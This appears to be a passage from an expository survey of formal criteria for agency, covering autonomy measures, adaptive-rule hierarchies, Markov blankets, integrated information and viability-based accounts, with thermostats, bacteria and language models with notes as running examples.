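If the thermostat's last reading was outside the band from 19 to 21 degrees, it settles the position of the switch. If the reading was inside the band, the position depends on the thermostat's own previous state. Suppose the room is inside the band half the time and the heater is then equally likely to be on or off. The autonomy for m = 1 is

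A₁ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

But somebody with a longer temperature record can tell whether the heater is on by checking whether the room last left the band at the cold end or the hot end. The thermostat's autonomy falls to zero when m is large enough, because its apparent independence came only from its memory of earlier temperatures. In a short summary of the work, Bertschinger (2009) also reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

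The go network has no autonomy. Its next move depends only on the board, so once the board is known, its previous move doesn't help predict the next one. Choosing randomly between good moves doesn't give it autonomy, because the randomness adds equally to both terms and cancels out.

A digital clock in a windowless room scores far higher than either. Its surroundings give no information about the time, while its current display determines the next one. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the clock's autonomy is log₂ 1,440 ≈ 10.5 bits, or 16.4 bits if it also displays seconds. Albantakis notes that the second term is always zero in a deterministic system. The measure is then how unpredictable the system is to someone who knows only its surroundings, so any mechanism that runs through many states by itself will score highly.

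Bertschinger and his colleagues found that the measure works well if the system can't influence its environment, but that it also misleads if the system has full control over its environment. Subtracting what the environment reveals then also subtracts the system's own contribution. For example, if a pianist plays alone and her environment is the sound in the room, someone who has heard the piece so far can usually predict the next note. Knowing her state of mind adds little, so her autonomy comes out low, although she caused every sound. In such cases, *Autonomy* recommends ignoring the environment and using the mutual information between the system's successive states.

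That alternative has a weakness too. A stairwell light switches on or off whenever somebody presses the button. If people press it at random half the time, knowing the light's current state doesn't by itself help us predict its next one. If we also know whether someone pressed the button, we can predict the next state exactly. The light's autonomy is therefore 0 bits by the alternative measure and 1 bit by the original one. Bertschinger and his colleagues accept that the result in such cases can't be attributed to either the system or the environment alone.

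Most systems of interest both influence their surroundings and respond to them, so a recording may not reveal which side caused a correlation. Bertschinger and his colleagues define a causal version of their measure for observers who know how the parts interact. In Albantakis's version, the experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states and watches what follows, because the system may never visit some of them in ordinary use. Albantakis adds that values calculated from recordings depend on the task the system was doing, so they are not properties of the system alone.

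*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) offers a version that is easier to apply to ordinary recordings. It compares how well a variable's own past predicts its future with how well the past of its surroundings does. The clock would also score high on this measure.

All these calculations depend on first separating the system from its environment. Bertschinger and his colleagues initially took this distinction for granted but came to doubt that it is as unproblematic as it seems. For example, if a language model keeps notes in a file and the file counts as part of the system, the system's past largely determines what it does next. The same behaviour shows hardly any autonomy if the file counts as part of the environment.

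Some later work treats information flow as only one ingredient of agency. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He formally defines entities, actions and perceptions, but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) more ambitiously use information theory to describe intentional action. They propose measuring five features together: conflict, cognitive control, memory, origin within the agent, and the complexity of the behaviour. They call the result a blueprint for an operational definition. Combining several measures should help with the clock, which has a rich inner sequence but presumably no conflict to resolve.

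### Systems that change their own rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for agency in how a system's response to its input changes over time. They argue that outward behaviour is a poor guide to agency because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They sort systems into three classes.

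- In **Class I**, the output is proportional to the input, apart from noise: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). The factor α may drift, but never because of the input. Nothing carries over from earlier inputs, and anyone who knows the system can work out the input from the output.
- In **Class II**, the system transforms its input by a fixed rule, R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t). It may remember earlier inputs and may lose information, but the rule stays the same.
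- In **Class III**, the system's own output alters the rule: R_t = 𝒯_t[I_t] + ε_t and 𝒯_{t+1} = 𝒢(𝒯_t, R_t).

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents. They claim only that being Class III is necessary, because definitions of agency usually require something more, such as goals or a model of the world. They also distinguish this kind of adaptation from learning, which involves improving at something.

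They demonstrated the classes with three simulated circuits. The first was a switch, which they call a thermostat. The second was a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current. The third was a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity based on its recent activity. They sent the same kinds of rising and falling signals through all three and plotted output against input. The switch produced two straight lines. The plain memristor traced the same loop each time, because its response to a given voltage depended on earlier input. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted.

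Two further tests supported the same conclusion. As the signal sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the adaptive memristor became more sensitive, while the plain one settled at a constant level. When the signal flipped abruptly between positive and negative, the adaptive memristor's output lagged increasingly behind, while the plain one's small delay stayed the same.

An experimenter can run these tests without opening the system, but she has to control its input. The results are also less precise than the paper's title suggests. Kagan and colleagues say they don't try to quantify adaptivity exactly, and in their simulations, a visible drift separates the second and third circuits. Class III is also not enough for agency, since it includes the adaptive memristor, a simple circuit that has no desires.

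The thermostat is hard to place in the scheme. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but list "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Their simulated thermostat, unlike a real one, switches on a fixed schedule regardless of its input. The thermostat with a band from 19 to 21 degrees belongs in Class II, since it stores its last state and its "on" signal is the same whether the room is at 10 degrees or 18. The thermostat fails the condition for agency in either class.

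The frozen go network is also in Class II, but during training it is in Class III, because the results of its games change its parameters. This agrees with the conclusions in *Discovering Agents*. It is less clear that agency requires a changing rule, because a cat whose brain stopped adapting halfway through a pounce would still be trying to catch the bird.

A deeper problem is that the difference between Class II and Class III depends on how we describe the system. The plain memristor's response changes with its internal state, but Kagan and colleagues count its rule as fixed because its equations stay the same. The adaptive memristor's equations also stay the same, and it has a few more internal variables, so we could describe it as a Class II system with more memory. In general, 𝒢 is a fixed rule, so any Class III system becomes a Class II system if we count 𝒯_t as part of its state.

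Whether Class III requires changing parameters or only a changing internal state matters most for language models. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks as examples of Class III. These networks carry an internal state from one step to the next, but their parameters are normally fixed after training. If a changing internal state is enough, a frozen language model that reads its own earlier output before each new step should qualify too. If the parameters have to change, neither the language model nor a recurrent network with fixed parameters qualifies.

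## Where an agent begins and ends

Whether a frozen language model has a changing internal state depends on whether the text it has already written counts as part of it. Most tests of agency require someone to decide first what the system includes. This is easy for a thermostat, which comes in a case, but not for an ant colony or a program spread over several computers. Several research groups have therefore tried to calculate where a system's boundary lies.

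### Markov blankets

The best-known attempt to define an agent's boundary comes from the free energy principle, a theory of life and the brain by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It treats living things as minimising free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly a system's implicit model of the world fits what it senses. The theory requires a boundary between the system and the world, which it defines using a concept from statistics.

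A **Markov blanket** for a set of variables is the smallest group of other variables that, once we know them, makes the set independent of everything else. If z stands for the inside, s for the outside and b for the blanket, then

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) · p(z | b).

In the barometer example, the air pressure is a Markov blanket for the needle, because someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm by looking at the needle.

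In a system that acts, the blanket has two parts. **Sensory states** directly influence the inside, and **active states** directly influence the outside. For a thermostat, the temperature reading is a sensory state, the heater switch is an active state, and the memory of its last setting is inside. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that an observer can work out the system's policy from how the blanket behaves over time. But the equations are symmetrical, so a blanket, like plasticity and empowerment, doesn't show which side is the agent.

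Keeping the inside and the outside from interacting directly doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket. If two prisoners exchange notes through a guard, someone who reads only today's note can still learn about one prisoner from the other, because both remember earlier notes. This is no longer possible once that person has read every note. The traditional version of the free energy principle defines a blanket using the system's state at a single moment, and *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) shows how hard it is to get such a blanket in two standard models. Beck and Ramstead define it using the whole history instead.

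Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, arguing that the literature confuses two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a model and shows which variables matter for an inference. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. In the barometer example, the air pressure is the needle's Pearl blanket but not its physical boundary. If a modeller adds the metal capsule that the air squeezes, the capsule becomes the blanket, although the barometer hasn't changed. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that Markov blankets could help to identify real boundaries, but only with extra philosophical premises that don't follow from the mathematics.

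Defenders replied. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that both kinds of blanket are the same construct, applied in one case to static inference and in the other to systems that change randomly over time. It also argues that scientists can use this construct as a tool without claiming that it reveals what exists. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets are rare only in small systems and that essentially all physical systems have them. It adds that the theory applies to "things", which the theory defines as having blankets.

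These replies defend the mathematics, but they make blankets much less useful as a test of agency. If nearly everything has a blanket, then having one is no evidence of being an agent. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) attributes a blanket to a cup as well as to its user, and has to add that these are different kinds of boundary. And if the blanket is only a tool, the observer chooses the boundary. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) also reaches this conclusion, but on the grounds that anyone who wants to know what her own actions cause must represent the boundary between herself and the world, which places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

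### Choosing among blankets

Beck and Ramstead concede that a blanket marks only one possible way to divide a system in two. Ten variables can be labelled as inside, blanket or outside in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, before checking which labellings satisfy the equation. Their program searches for the labelling that gives the simplest accurate description of the whole system, and it lets the labels change over time.

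They tried it on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and the one at the far end swings out. The program most often labelled whichever balls were moving as the object and the others as the environment. The next most common solution labelled the stationary balls as the blanket, a moving ball on one side as the object, and a moving ball on the other side as the environment. Both divisions are reasonable, but neither is a fact about the toy's parts.

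A burning fuse gave a clearer result. For each of 200 simulated flames, the program received the fuel, oxygen and temperature at 200 points along the fuse. It usually labelled the burning zone as the object, with a blanket at its front and back edges, and the object vanished when the flame went out. In some runs it labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these solutions scored worse. The result is a counterexample to critics' claim that something whose material constantly changes can't have a Markov blanket. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that they have metaphysical significance. This position is close to Dennett's view of real patterns.

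A description that is simple for an observer may have little to do with how the system itself works. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, criticize the free energy principle for blurring the two. An observer can describe a steam engine's governor, which closes a valve when the engine runs too fast, as inferring the engine's speed, although the governor contains no model of anything. Horibe and Suzuki propose looking for summary variables that the system forms for itself and that then constrain its parts. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually means that oxygen will soon run out. They also require that the system generate its own constraints, so they count the bacterium as a minimal agent and exclude language models, whose objectives come from their designers.

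Asking whose summary we are looking at adds usefully to the debate about blankets, but answering is harder. Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge that the available measures are still an outsider's evaluations. Their evidence for the bacterium is also weaker than it looks. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, populations of *E. coli* evolved a weaker link between the two. Evolution, the process that created the bacteria, made this change, and retraining would change a language model in a similar way.

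### Parts that constrain one another

Integrated information theory defines the boundary using interventions. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised it as a theory of consciousness, but its central quantity, Φ (phi), can be used without accepting its claims about consciousness. Φ measures how much more a system constrains its own past and future as a whole than its parts do separately.

To calculate it, an experimenter picks a candidate set of elements and holds everything else fixed. She puts the set into each of its possible states and records what follows. From this she works out how much the current state of each group of elements constrains what came before and what comes next. Then she cuts the connections from one part of the set to the rest, in every possible way, and finds the cut that makes the least difference:

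Φ = min over cuts of D(intact system, cut system),

where D is the distance between the two sets of constraints. Two lamps that each copy the other's last state have a Φ above zero, because every cut destroys something. If the second lamp ignores the first, a cut between the first and the second changes nothing, so Φ is zero. The boundary goes around a set whose Φ would fall if she added or removed any element.

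Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, applied this to a simulated creature that moves left and right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others, which it does correctly 97.7 percent of the time. Its brain has two sensors, two motors and three hidden elements that all influence one another. The boundary goes around the hidden elements. The sensors only send signals in and the motors only receive them, so any set that includes a sensor or motor has a Φ of zero. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the sensors and motors are technically part of the environment, which is a strange result for a theory of agency because it leaves the creature without any means of acting.

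The method also selects a scale. Albantakis and colleagues built the hidden elements and motors out of logic gates, without changing the creature's behaviour. Φ was only 0.032 at the level of the gates but higher for the three hidden elements, so by this measure the larger-scale system is more autonomous.

The computation needed to calculate Φ exactly grows so quickly with the number of elements that it is infeasible for an animal's brain. Even the 43 gates in the hidden elements form 2⁴³, or about 8.8 trillion, possible subsets. The standard software couldn't exhaustively calculate Φ for all 43 gates, so Albantakis and colleagues took shortcuts that relied on the system's modular design. They could not rule out that a smaller set of gates, or another way of grouping them, would have a higher Φ.

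The measure is also controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have an enormous Φ while doing nothing of interest, and Tononi accepted this consequence. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Their complaint was mainly about consciousness, but Aaronson's grid is a problem for boundaries too, since by this measure it would be more unified than most animals. Φ also depends on wiring rather than behaviour. A circuit without feedback could reproduce the block-catching creature's movements for the length of a trial, yet it would have no boundary.

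Once an agent's boundary is drawn, an observer can ask how much of an action comes from inside it. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved similar creatures for 30,000 generations. Hidden elements made up a larger share of the immediate causes of movement in creatures with one sensor than in creatures with two, presumably because those with one had to rely more on memory. But giving creatures with two sensors a harder task weakened the immediate causes inside them and spread those causes over more elements, so difficulty alone doesn't move the causes inwards.

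### A boundary that moves

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia define agency operationally in terms of integrated information (Φ). They doubt that an agent's boundary is fixed, and suggest that agency consists in extending and contracting it. Their model has only a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E. E affects S, S affects M, and M affects both E and S.

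When this direct influence is strong, S and M form the most integrated unit. When it is weak, the most integrated unit includes the environment. At a strength of about 1.1, the boundary moves back and forth between the two. If ΔΦ is the Φ of S and M minus the Φ of the whole system, the proposed measure of agency is

A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|,

where the angle brackets are averages over time. If ΔΦ is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, then A = 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. If it is always 0.1, then A = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. A system scores above zero only if its boundary sometimes moves.

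Aguilera and colleagues also evolved simple agents to stay on the lit side of a two-square world. At most strengths of the agents' connections with the environment, most of the best agents scored zero on A. The main exception was near a strength of 1, where they suspect the task was possible but not easy. An agent can therefore do well with a score of zero, which suggests that A measures one style of interaction rather than agency in general. The idea of a moving boundary is still attractive. Aguilera and colleagues compare it with the way a person and a tool can work as a single device while the work goes smoothly.

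### Patterns in space and time

When a thing's boundary moves, we need a way to tell what makes it the same thing from one moment to the next. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, a small shape called a glider moves across the grid and soon consists of entirely different cells. A method that finds objects separately at each moment then has to match the objects at one moment to those at the next, which becomes ambiguous when two gliders collide. Biehl avoids this by looking at whole histories and defining an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable.

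To test a pattern, he divides it into parts and compares the probability of the whole with the probability it would have if the parts were independent:

log₂ [ p(whole) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ].

The smallest value over all possible divisions is the pattern's **complete local integration**, and the pattern is an entity if this is above zero.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be showing heads or tails, and nobody touches it. The history "heads, heads, heads" over three moments has a probability of 1/2. If all three moments were independent, the probability would be 1/8. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/8 is 4, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If only one moment were independent of the other two, the probability would be 1/4, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The smaller number is the amount of integration, so the coin's history is an entity with 1 bit. If there is a second untouched coin, the two histories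 together have a probability of 1/4. The product of their separate probabilities is also 1/4, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so the coins are separate entities.

Biehl relates the idea to the fact that whole organisms are much more common than partial ones, so finding one half of a mouse makes the other half more likely. But he notes that soap bubbles also pass the test, as does the coin. The method therefore identifies candidates for agency but doesn't show which of them are agents. It is also impractical for large systems without approximations, since a pattern of only ten variables can be divided in 115,974 ways.

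David Krakauer, Nils Bertschinger and three colleagues published a related information theory of individuality in 2020. They define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. Their central measure is the mutual information between the collection's successive states, I(S_t; S_{t+1}). Another version of the measure is the same as Bertschinger's earlier measure of autonomy.

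Suppose two sisters each own a coat, red or blue with equal odds, and swap coats every evening. The color one sister wears today doesn't help predict the color she will wear tomorrow, so she carries 0 bits forward. The pair carries 2 bits, so on this measure the pair is the individual. But adding parts to a collection can never reduce this quantity, so an observer also needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Aguilera and colleagues object to such methods in general, because correlations in a recording don't directly show where one system ends and another begins.

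### A flame, a colony and a language model

Most of these methods would count a candle flame as a thing. The fuse experiment suggests a blanket at the edge of the burning zone. A flame at one moment makes a flame just above the same wick much more probable at the next, so its history should also pass Biehl's test, although the gas in it is always changing. The most integrated unit, as measured by Φ, might extend further and include some of the candle, because the flame's heat melts the wax that feeds it. None of this shows that the flame is pursuing anything. Some theorists would add that the flame helps maintain its own boundary, but that is a different criterion.

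Where the agent begins and ends in an ant colony depends on the scale. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) explains that the blanket of a composite system is made up of the portions of its parts' blankets that remain exposed to their shared environment. A colony's blanket would then include an ant's feelers when they touch a leaf but not when they touch another ant. Scent trails are outside every ant but arguably inside the colony, because they carry messages between its members. Biehl's test can count both the ant and the colony as entities, because the parts of each make one another more probable. Φ could also peak at both levels. An ant's brain is probably more integrated than its colony, but nobody could do the calculation. The same ambiguity affects firms.

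The language model with tools has several possible boundaries, one inside another. The smallest contains only the network, which takes in text and outputs the next token. A wider one adds the scaffold (the program that repeatedly calls the network), the running transcript and a file of notes. An even wider one also includes the tools.

The network exchanges only text with the rest of the system, so the text it reads and writes forms a Markov blanket around it. User messages, tool calls and tool results form another blanket around the network, scaffold and notes. The definition gives no reason to prefer either blanket. It also leaves out the parameters, which hold most of the model's skill, because they never vary and a constant is statistically independent of everything.

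Φ rules out the smallest boundary. Signals travel through the network in only one direction while it produces a single token, so its Φ is zero. A loop appears only when the scaffold feeds the new token back in, so an integrated whole would have to include the transcript. It might also include some tools, such as a search engine, whose results affect the next query. A tool that sends an email nobody answers is outside the loop, like the simulated creature's motors. But the user is also in a loop with the model, and calculating which of these sets has the highest Φ is impossible. Aguilera and colleagues' moving boundary may be a better description. It would include a code editor while the model is testing and correcting a program, and exclude it while the model is answering a question about history.

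Biehl's approach is most useful for the notes. If the model writes a note on Monday and reads it on Friday, what happens in one session makes what happens in the other more probable, so the two sessions belong to one entity. Without the note or some other connection, they are separate entities. The same reasoning applies to the thousands of conversations that a company may run on one set of parameters. For an observer who knows the parameters, unconnected conversations are independent, so each is a separate entity. An observer who doesn't know which model is running can learn about one conversation from another, so for that observer they form a single pattern.

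The choice of what to count as part of an agent can change an experiment's result. Suppose a user tells a model on Monday that two of its tools have swapped functions, and on Friday the model picks the right tool by consulting a note it kept. Without the note, the network would have picked the wrong tool, so the agent has adapted to the change only if the notes count as part of it. Experimenters should therefore report which parts they counted as the agent and repeat the test with the notes removed.

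## Goals of a system's own: organisms and artefacts

An experimenter has to decide where the agent ends when studying a language model and its notes, but a bacterium makes its own boundary. It builds its membrane out of what it eats, keeps repairing it, and dies if it stops. Many biologists and philosophers think that this is also what makes it an agent. On their view, an agent must have a stake in what it does. Things can go well or badly for a bacterium, whereas a thermostat is not harmed if it lets the pipes freeze.

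### Three conditions and their hard cases

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. They expect nobody to dispute this description. They derive three conditions from it and hold that anything meeting all three is an agent.

The first is **individuality**: the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody works there. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would die out alone. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps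 the chemicals close enough together to react. The food supply affects this network but doesn't depend on it, so it belongs to the environment.

Unlike the statistical methods for finding boundaries, this test requires knowing which processes sustain which others. A candle flame arguably passes it, because the flame's heat vaporises the wax and the burning vapour supplies the heat.

**Interactional asymmetry** means that the system must be the active source of what happens between it and its environment. One obvious reading is that the agent supplies the energy. But when a bird glides towards a perch, the wind does nearly all the work, and gliding is still something the bird does. Another reading is statistical, and looks for changes in the system that regularly come before changes outside it. Here the hard case is a person diving off a cliff, whose movements differ from those of a person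 falling off it for only a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causing the whole event. They write the state of the system as S and that of the environment as E:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side influences the other under a set of conditions Q. The third applies only during some interval T, when the system changes some of those conditions. The bird tilts a wing with little effort, and the wind then carries it somewhere else. The flame presumably fails this test, because it doesn't adjust how it draws in air or wax to suit its situation. However, Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses which things to treat as conditions and which as ordinary variables. *Discovering Agents* has much the same problem separating rules from variables.

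The third condition is **normativity**. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from inside her body and uses her own energy, but it isn't something she does. Barandiaran and colleagues explain that no norm of hers applies to the tremor, so it can neither succeed nor fail. A planet can't fail to follow its orbit either. They add that the norm must come from the system's own organisation, not from an observer's opinion of what the system ought to do.

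All three conditions are necessary. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual whose need for warmth is being met, but the mother is acting, not the kitten. A cell that takes in water by osmosis may benefit from it without doing anything to bring it about.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that regulates its interactions with the environment in ways that help to sustain it. They think being alive is enough for agency but not required, because habits also sustain themselves by being exercised, and a network of habits might have norms of its own. They hoped for a definition that someone could apply almost automatically to a simulation with unlabelled variables, but they concede that theirs can't yet be applied that way.

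### How a bacterium finds sugar

*E. coli* swims by turning several long, helical filaments, each with its own motor. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards. When some of them reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles. Receptors in the membrane control how often this happens. When no sugar is attached to them, they keep an enzyme active, which adds phosphate to a small protein that drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. Sugar makes the enzyme less active, so the cell keeps swimming forwards. A slower chemical change to the receptors then cancels this effect, which lets the cell compare sugar levels over time.

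Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent when its swimming depends on its metabolism. But the biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some substances it can't digest. The circuit just described responds to whatever fits the receptors, whether or not the cell can use it. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a part that follows a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the rest, acts as an external constraint on the system. On a strict reading, this makes the sugar circuit something like a thermostat that the bacterium carries around. *E. coli* also has receptors that respond to its own energy supply, and these fit the definition better. Bacterial swimming is therefore a less clear example of minimal agency than its frequent use suggests, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open.

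In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) ask whether an organism as a whole can cause anything. When a swimming bacterium tumbles, the cause might instead be the physics of its smallest particles, some part of the cell, or the surroundings. They propose eight criteria that, if all met, would rule out these three alternatives. The table summarises each criterion and applies it to the bacterium.

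| Criterion | What it asks for | The bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings | The membrane does this, and receptors carry signals across it |
| Persistence | Lasting long enough to have effects | The cell lasts by constantly replacing its material |
| Endogenous activity | Starting some of its own activity | It runs and tumbles without any sugar, which only changes how often |
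| Holistic integration | No single part accounts for what the system does | Metabolism powers the swimming that feeds metabolism |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Small-scale physics leaves the outcome open | Random molecular collisions affect when it tumbles |
| Multiple realisability | Many small-scale arrangements amount to the same state of the system | Countless arrangements of molecules produce the same tumble |
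| Historicity | The system's past helps explain its responses | The last few seconds set the receptors' sensitivity, and evolution shaped the receptors |
| Agent-level normativity | Things are good or bad for the system as a whole | Food keeps the whole cell alive |

Endogenous activity is the most useful addition because an experimenter can look for it. If a system does nothing until an external stimulus acts on it, the stimulus may explain everything it does. Potter and Mitchell point out that a typical mental task adds only 1 to 2 percent to the background activity of the relevant brain areas, so a stimulus mostly adjusts what the brain was already doing.

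Low-level indeterminacy is harder to accept. Potter and Mitchell treat each criterion as necessary, so if physics turned out to be deterministic, no organism would ever have caused anything in their sense. Their account therefore seems to depend heavily on a question that biologists can't settle. They also treat the criteria as matters of degree but offer no scale, so the list describes a bacterium well but can't be used to score its agency.

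Several of the criteria also fit machines. The go-playing network's parameters result from its past games, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The machines do worst on maintaining themselves and on having anything go well or badly for them, and they fail Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions on the same two points.

### Measuring what is at stake

Viability is a system's capacity to stay in the states in which it continues to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use it to separate information that matters to a system from other information it carries. They scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, let time pass, and measure how much viability the system has lost.

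Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If an experimenter moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more birds would starve within the year. Swapping rocks between fields would not change how many crumble. Hurricanes are a better test than rocks because they need a constant supply of energy from a warm sea. But a hurricane moved to another warm sea would be about as strong an hour later, so it wasn't using information about the first sea.

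In symbols, the system starts in state X₀ and the environment in state Y₀, with joint probabilities p(x₀, y₀). Full scrambling replaces these with p(x₀)p(y₀), which leaves each side as it was but destroys every correlation between them. After a time τ, the value of the information is

ΔV = V(p_τ) − V(p̂_τ),

where p_τ describes the system as it would normally be and p̂_τ describes it after scrambling. For V, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy, because the arrangements of matter that make up a living thing are a tiny fraction of all the possible ones. A system whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be in one of them.

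They also define the amount of **semantic information**, the least information that a partly scrambled system can keep without any change in its viability. In their simulation, a creature stands in the middle of a row of five squares. It knows which square holds food, and all five are equally likely, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. But it can eat from a neighbouring square, so it would do just as well if it couldn't tell the middle three squares apart. It only has to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the entropy is

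−2 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 = 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits have no effect on the creature's viability. Scrambling all the information lowers its viability by about 22 bits within five steps, because a creature that misses its food usually ends up in a disordered "dead" state.

A bacterium keeps sampling its surroundings, so an experimenter would scramble the information flowing into the cell at each step instead of the correlations at the start. For a mutant that swims away from food, that information would have negative value, because the mutant would do better without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, though they leave open which version of the measure is best for identifying agents.

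They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that this choice is less arbitrary than choosing a utility function, because entropy is defined for any physical system and an agent has to survive to achieve almost anything else. Even so, low entropy is a poor proxy for being alive, since a frozen bacterium would presumably have very low entropy.

A firm has plenty of semantic information, because it would soon go bankrupt if it lost track of its costs and its rivals' prices. Scrambling a thermostat's readings does it no harm over a day, but it might over ten years, because the owner would notice the cold and throw the thermostat out. A company might likewise withdraw a language model that had stopped giving useful answers. Survival of this kind can count even though it depends on somebody else's decision, since a lapdog's survival depends on its owner too.

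Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, offer another measure. Their viability function V measures how far a system is from irreversible breakdown, given its own state x and the state E of its environment. Over a period T, a system with the policy π can expect a total viability of

J(π) = E_π [ ∫₀ᵀ V(x(t), E(t)) dt ],

and its agency is how strongly this total depends on the policy:

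𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|.

Suppose the mouse on the ice will starve unless it finds the cheese, and that viability is 1 if it eats and 0 if it doesn't. If it goes right with probability r, it eats with probability 0.3 + 0.4r. The slope is 0.4, so its agency is 0.4. If it never slipped and the cheese were always on the right, its agency would be 1. If somebody were going to feed the mouse anyway, its agency would be 0. A real policy has a slope for every option in every situation, and the formula doesn't specify how to combine them into one number.

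The mouse's score is 0.4 whichever way it goes, so by this formula a mouse that always chooses badly has as much agency as one that chooses well. The formula measures how much depends on the choice. It also implies that a person has more agency on a cliff path than on a sofa, so it seems closer to a definition of danger than of agency.

Both measures also have trouble with goals unrelated to survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure counts an amateur chess player's knowledge of openings as meaningless because it won't help her live longer, even though she is clearly trying to win. Barandiaran and colleagues can avoid this result by treating her chess as a self-sustaining habit, but this requires a definition of viability for a habit.

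### The argument from imposed goals

The case against artificial agents combines these ideas. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts according to norms, so what it does can succeed or fail.
2. The norms must be its own, and not just those of an owner or observer.
3. A system's norms are its own only if they arise from the way it keeps itself in existence.
4. An artefact's existence doesn't depend on what it does.
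5. Its objectives come from designers and users.
6. So an artefact has no norms of its own and is not an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues defend the first two premises and say that systems that only optimise an externally fixed function are not models of agency. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) supports the third. It argues that a living system acts on its own behalf because it must maintain its own organisation from within, and ceases to be a living system when it stops. Solé and colleagues support the fourth and fifth by pointing out that people can copy, pause, reset or restart artificial systems without loss, and that these systems rarely suffer irreversible consequences when they fail. They conclude that artificial systems combine great computing power with low agency, which is a milder conclusion than the argument's.

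The fifth premise supports the argument less than it appears to. Natural selection gave the bacterium its receptors, and people get many of their goals from parents and teachers. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that social norms can originate outside the individual, as long as the individual adopts them and is affected by success or failure. On their account, then, a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is.

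The remaining premise, the fourth, is mostly true of present machines but not of every possible one. A robot that had to find its own fuel would have something to lose. Solé and colleagues mention the homeostat, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in the early days of cybernetics. Whenever it left its viable range, it rewired itself at random until it was stable again.

The third step is the weakest. It explains well how anything could first come to matter to a collection of chemicals, but that doesn't show that goals can't arise in other ways. Suppose doctors could completely copy a woman every night and restore her after any accident. When she crossed a road, she would still be trying to reach the other side, even though she had less to lose.

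### Agency as a set of capacities

Functional accounts drop the third premise. They count a goal as the system's own if it guides what the system does, whoever put it there. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by trial and error for reward satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He adds that such systems can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase, if they use a model of their environment to search ahead. The fact that an engineer chooses the reward hardly distinguishes these systems from animals, since evolution shaped what animals find rewarding.

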